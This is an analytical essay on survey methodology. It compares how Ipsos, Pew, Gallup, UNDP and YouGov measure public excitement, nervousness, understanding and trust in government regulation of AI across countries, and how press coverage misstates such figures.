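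The same thing happens with single countries. According to the Malay Mail (2026), 82% of "Malaysians" said that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, against a global average of 62%. The question is about people in work, and Ipsos's Malaysian samples cover only the connected segment of the population, so the 82% describes a much narrower group than Malaysians as a whole. This problem has less effect on the article's main point, that Malaysians are positive about AI in their own lives but less sure about the job market and the economy, because that contrast is between answers from the same people.

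Press coverage sometimes omits the pollster's name. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) credits "the Stanford report" with the finding that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI. A reader who wants to know how the question was asked would have to consult the Index to learn that Ipsos ran the survey. The article's full headline also refers to "declining public trust", but the 31% figure cannot show a decline because Ipsos first asked the question in 2025. The averages for the two older statements about trust in AI and the companies that use it fell by 2 or 3 points between 2023 and 2024 and then hardly changed.

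Careful wording takes little extra space. The Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, carries a summary of the 2026 wave in which "on average across 32 countries" 49% think AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs. A comment in Ipsos's (2026) release for the Indian press describes "Indian consumers" as optimistic, but ends by explaining that these are the views of people who are of a "higher socio economic class" and "more urban centric". A journalist could keep that caveat by writing "well-off urban Indians".

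## Checking the question and comparing Ipsos with Pew, YouGov and others

Two polls can report very different levels of worry about AI without either being wrong if they asked different questions. GovAI's research overview, *What does the public think about AI*, warns that results depend heavily on framing, as well as on sampling and timing. Some features of the Ipsos AI Monitor's wording probably raise its percentages, which matters most when comparing its figures with another pollster's.

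### What respondents are agreeing to

Most of the AI Monitor's core statements are about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which directs attention to things people might buy or use. Someone can like a translation app and still be alarmed by what AI might do to elections, but the statement about excitement measures only the first feeling.

After the 2022 wave, respondents also had to decide for themselves what AI meant, as the question printed in Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) has no definition. What people picture has probably changed too. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Asked what AI meant to them, people generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Ipsos fielded the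 2022 wave in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and told respondents that AI meant "computers and robots". The 2022 wave and the later ones may therefore have measured reactions to different things.

Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It is stronger in some countries than in others, so it is more likely to distort country rankings than trends. The AI Monitor doesn't measure it directly, but adding the percentages for "excited" and "nervous" gives a rough indication. In 2025 the sum was 137 in Thailand, 132 in Malaysia and 130 in India, compared with 82 in Belgium and 75 in Japan. All ten countries with a sum above 110 had connected samples or, in India's case, an urban one.

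A high sum can also mean that people sincerely have mixed feelings. Either way, subtracting nervousness from excitement cancels anything that raises both by the same amount. Ranking the 30 countries by this balance instead of by excitement alone moves Japan from 16th to sixth and India from joint eighth to 15th. The top and bottom of the ranking change less. Indonesia is still first, at +37, and the five lowest countries are Canada, Australia, the United States, Great Britain and Ireland.

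The 2026 wave has a more striking example from India, where 67% agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway" and 63% agreed with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". At least 30% of the sample therefore agreed with both.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the word "always" leaves room for someone who lets AI draft emails unchecked but distrusts it on medical questions. Each statement also combines a claim about trust with a claim about behaviour, so some people may have responded to only one half. Still, at least 30% of respondents must have agreed with both, and it is hard to believe that so many had such a distinction in mind. In an earlier American version, Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, about two in three AI users agreed with the first idea and only 29% with the second, so the two groups could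 have been entirely separate.

### What a middle option does

Ipsos had already surveyed attitudes to AI for the World Economic Forum before the AI Monitor began. Ipsos (2019) put four statements to 20,107 adults in 27 countries, after defining AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. On whether they were worried about the use of AI, 41% agreed, 27% disagreed and 32% chose "neither agree nor disagree". (The release gives two sets of interview dates, one in April and May and the other in May and June.)

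The Forum's announcement, as carried in Eurasia Review's *Public Concern Around Use Of Artificial Intelligence Is Widespread, Poll Finds*, calls the 32% "undecided". Some may have been, but others may have been slightly worried or uninterested. About a third also chose the middle option on each of the other statements, including the one that AI should be banned altogether, which suggests that many people chose it because it was offered.

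Among those who took a side, 60% were worried (41 ÷ 68), so Ipsos's headline would have been 60% instead of 41% if it had left out the middle option and everyone else had split the same way. In the 2025 AI Monitor, only about 8% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI products make them nervous, so that scale probably has no midpoint. This is a good reason not to treat 41% "worried" in 2019, 39% "nervous" in 2022 and 52% "nervous" in 2023 as a trend.

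An explicit "not sure" option can have a similar effect. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), from a US survey that June, 25% were not sure whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 33% were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead in developing AI. The same survey asked how important it was for the United States to lead, without offering "not sure", and almost everyone answered. The topics differ in difficulty, but polls without a "not sure" option will tend to report more opinions.

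### Excited, concerned or both

Pew's spring 2025 survey is the best comparison for the AI Monitor because 21 of its 25 countries were also in that year's AI Monitor. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, and used probability panels in Australia and the United States. Members of the US panel mostly answer online. Pew's samples also include people over 74.

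In its *Topline questionnaire* (2025), Pew Research Center asks people to choose one answer for how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them feel: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The medians across the 25 countries were 16% more excited, 34% more concerned and 42% equally both. The AI Monitor's averages for the same year were 52% excited and 53% nervous.

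| % | Ipsos: excited | Ipsos: nervous | Pew: more excited | Pew: equally both | Pew: more concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 38 | 64 | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Italy | 49 | 44 | 12 | 37 | 50 |
| South Korea | 69 | 40 | 22 | 61 | 16 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 16 | 39 | 19 |
| Indonesia | 80 | 43 | 14 | 49 | 32 |
| Average of the 21 shared countries | 50 | 51 | 15 | 44 | 35 |

The American results are compatible, although they look far apart. In Pew's survey, 10% were more excited than concerned and another 38% felt both equally, so 48% were at least as excited as concerned. Ipsos's 38% for excitement falls between 10% and 48%. Likewise, Ipsos's 64% for nervousness falls between the 50% who told Pew they were more concerned than excited and the 88% who were at least as concerned as excited. Wording could therefore account for the whole difference, although the samples may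 differ too. How people took the survey is a less likely explanation, since nearly all of these Americans answered online.

Wording alone explains the difference less convincingly elsewhere. In Indonesia, Pew's "more excited" and "equally both" groups together make up only 63%, compared with Ipsos's 80% for excitement. Ipsos's figure is also higher than Pew's combined one in Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. These six are the only shared countries where Ipsos had a connected or urban sample. In the other 15, Ipsos's figure is never higher.

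This fits the idea that Ipsos reaches a more enthusiastic part of the population in those six countries. It doesn't prove it, because someone who is mainly concerned about AI can still agree that AI products are exciting, and because Pew interviewed face to face in all six. Argentina is weak evidence against face-to-face interviewing as the explanation. Pew interviewed face to face there too, but Ipsos classes its Argentine sample as representative, and Ipsos's 43% is well below Pew's combined 54%. With only one such country, the published data cannot separate the effects of population, interviewing and acquiescence.

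In India, 19% of Pew's respondents said they were mainly concerned, one of the lowest shares in the survey, and 26% gave no answer to this question. Ipsos found that 65% of its respondents in India were nervous, the second-highest share among its 30 countries. A writer could present India as unusually calm or unusually anxious about AI, depending on which pollster they cited.

### Having heard of AI and claiming to understand it

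Ipsos and Pew also got different results on who knows about AI. In the 2025 AI Monitor, 91% of the Indonesian sample and 67% of the Indian sample said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Pew briefly explained the term, then asked people how much they had heard or read about AI.

| % | Ipsos: good understanding | Pew: heard a lot | Pew: heard a little | Pew: heard nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
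| Indonesia | 91 | 18 | 36 | 43 |
| India | 67 | 14 | 32 | 35 |
| Japan | 41 | 53 | 36 | 11 |

People can hardly understand AI without having heard of it, so if Pew's results are roughly right, at most 54% of Indonesian adults and 46% of Indian adults could honestly claim a good understanding. Ipsos's figures are 37 and 21 points above these limits.

Differences in population must explain much of the gap, because someone who has never heard of AI is unlikely to be on an online panel. Most Indian respondents in 2025 answered face to face, but that sample was urban. Acquiescence and overconfidence could also add to the gap, and some people may have told a Pew interviewer that they knew nothing just to get through the question.

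Japan shows the opposite pattern, with Pew's highest share of people who had heard a lot about AI but Ipsos's lowest share claiming to understand it. Sampling cannot easily explain this, since Ipsos considers its Japanese sample representative. Japanese respondents may be more modest, or more reluctant to agree with statements. They also had the lowest combined total for excitement and nervousness.

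Poushter and colleagues find that awareness of AI is higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.81 between awareness and GDP per capita. Someone who read only the AI Monitor might conclude instead that people in poorer countries know more about AI.

### Trusting one's own government

In 2025 the AI Monitor included the statement "I trust the government of [country] to regulate AI responsibly". The United States came last of the 30 countries, with 31% agreeing and 58% disagreeing. In its closest question, Pew asked how much people trusted their country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Among Americans, 44% had some or a lot of trust, and 47% had little or none. That put the United States sixth from the bottom of 25 countries, above Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan.

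Timing cannot explain the 13-point gap, because Pew interviewed its American sample for this question on 24–30 March 2025, during Ipsos's fieldwork. Most interviews in both surveys were online. That leaves the wording and the sample as possible explanations. Pew named the country and Ipsos named its government, which some respondents may have taken to mean the Trump administration. "Effectively" and "responsibly" are also different standards. Most of the Americans Pew counts as trusting chose "some trust", and someone with only some trust may not agree with the flat statement "I trust the government".

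Elsewhere, the gaps go in both directions. Trust was higher in Pew's survey than in Ipsos's in 14 of the 21 countries covered by both, including Canada (64% against 40%) and Germany (70% against 49%). Acquiescence cannot be the main cause of these gaps, because it would raise Ipsos's figures. In countries where Pew used interviewers, people may have been more reluctant to criticize their own country aloud. But no single explanation covers both Germany and Argentina, where Pew found only 33% trusting and 23% unsure, compared with Ipsos's 61% trusting.

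### Newer surveys and other pollsters

Two large surveys published in September 2026 seem to have opposite results. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across 37 countries. Five days later, Gallup published its own 37-country results, which *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarizes as optimism outweighing concern, though with high levels of worry in Western countries.

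People can feel positive about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. In the 2025 AI Monitor, 56% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, but slightly more people expected the job market to get worse (35%) than better (31%).

Gallup's result is partly due to its survey design. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. In the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, excitement was more common than nervousness in 14 of 30 countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. The surveys covered different countries at different dates, but those differences are hardly enough to explain the gap between Pew's two of 25 and Gallup's 34 of 37.

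Gallup designed its questions for the 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain that it first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. People resisted the choice, and one Indian participant answered "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup switched to separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happy, sad and worried. Ipsos similarly lets people say they are both excited and nervous. Both approaches have the weakness that some people tend to say yes. Pew's "equally" option also allows for mixed feelings, but it doesn't distinguish people who feel both strongly from those who barely feel either.

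Two of Gallup's other choices improve on the AI Monitor. It defines AI through common uses and the names of tools familiar in each country, because an abstract definition much like Ipsos's from 2022 confused participants more than it helped. It also asks first whether people have heard of AI, and can skip the later questions for those who have not. Anyone quoting a Gallup figure therefore needs to check whether the percentage is of all adults or only of those who have heard of AI. The difference could be large in a country like Indonesia.

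The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used telephone interviews to reach people whom online panels miss. Its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covers 21 countries with about 1,000 respondents each, all interviewed by telephone except in Germany and the United States, where the survey used online probability panels. Only ten of the countries were in the 2025 AI Monitor. The others include Bangladesh, Comoros, Fiji and Pakistan, which Ipsos has never covered in this series. Telephone interviews can include people without internet access, but not people without a phone. UNDP dialled random numbers only "in some cases", with quotas for age, sex and education, so comparing its survey with an opt-in panel would not isolate the effect of random sampling.

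YouGov is closer to Ipsos in method, since it also relies mainly on an opt-in panel. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that their results are free of the errors such panels share. When their results differ, the answer options are a sensible first thing to check. YouGov usually lets people answer "don't know" or "not sure", and a poll that does so will often have lower shares of both worried and enthusiastic people.

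### Which results recur

The correlations between the 2025 Ipsos and Pew results are a simple test of whether different surveys put countries in the same order. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of results rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises. With 21 countries, a correlation between about −0.43 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance.

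| Ipsos | Pew | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excited | More excited than concerned | 0.22 |
| Nervous | More concerned than excited | 0.27 |
| Excited minus nervous | More excited minus more concerned | 0.47 |
| Trust own government to regulate AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | 0.32 |
| Good understanding of AI | Heard or read a lot about AI | −0.61 |

The order of countries is therefore much less stable than the AI Monitor's rankings suggest. The difference between excitement and nervousness matches Pew's results better than either figure alone, perhaps because subtraction removes some of the effect of people's tendency to agree with statements and makes the Ipsos result more like Pew's question. Excluding India raises the correlation between nervousness and concern from 0.27 to 0.46.

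Ipsos's figure for excitement predicts the size of Pew's "more concerned" group (−0.51) better than its figure for nervousness does. This fits Pew's wording, since a person with average worries and no excitement counts as more concerned than excited. It would also help explain why the two surveys disagree about age. Poushter and colleagues found older adults more concerned than younger ones in 18 of 25 countries. In Ipsos's 2023 wave, nervousness was almost the same in every generation, at 51 or 52%. Excitement fell from 64% in Gen Z to 38% among Boomers, so older people may be less enthusiastic about AI rather than more afraid of it.

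Some country findings are similar in both surveys. Americans, Canadians and Australians are among the most worried, and South Koreans are among the least. Indonesians and Indians have high trust in their own governments to regulate AI, and the Japanese have little.

The evidence that Southeast Asians are enthusiastic about AI is weaker. Stanford HAI describes the region's countries as consistently the most optimistic, in an AI Index chapter that draws on both Ipsos and Pew. But in Indonesia, the only Southeast Asian country in Pew's 2025 survey, 14% of respondents were mainly excited and 32% were mainly concerned, both slightly below the medians.

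Trends may be more comparable across pollsters than levels. Between late 2021 and spring 2025, the share of Americans telling Ipsos that AI products make them nervous rose from 52% to 64%. In Pew's data, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. The levels are about 15 points apart, but the rises are 12 and 13 points. This similarity makes it less likely that the Ipsos increase was caused by the change after 2022 in how its survey introduced AI, at least in the United States.

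Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI and 9% were mainly excited. Pew's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* shows that concern had grown and excitement had dropped among young adults, the group that Ipsos's global averages show as the most enthusiastic.
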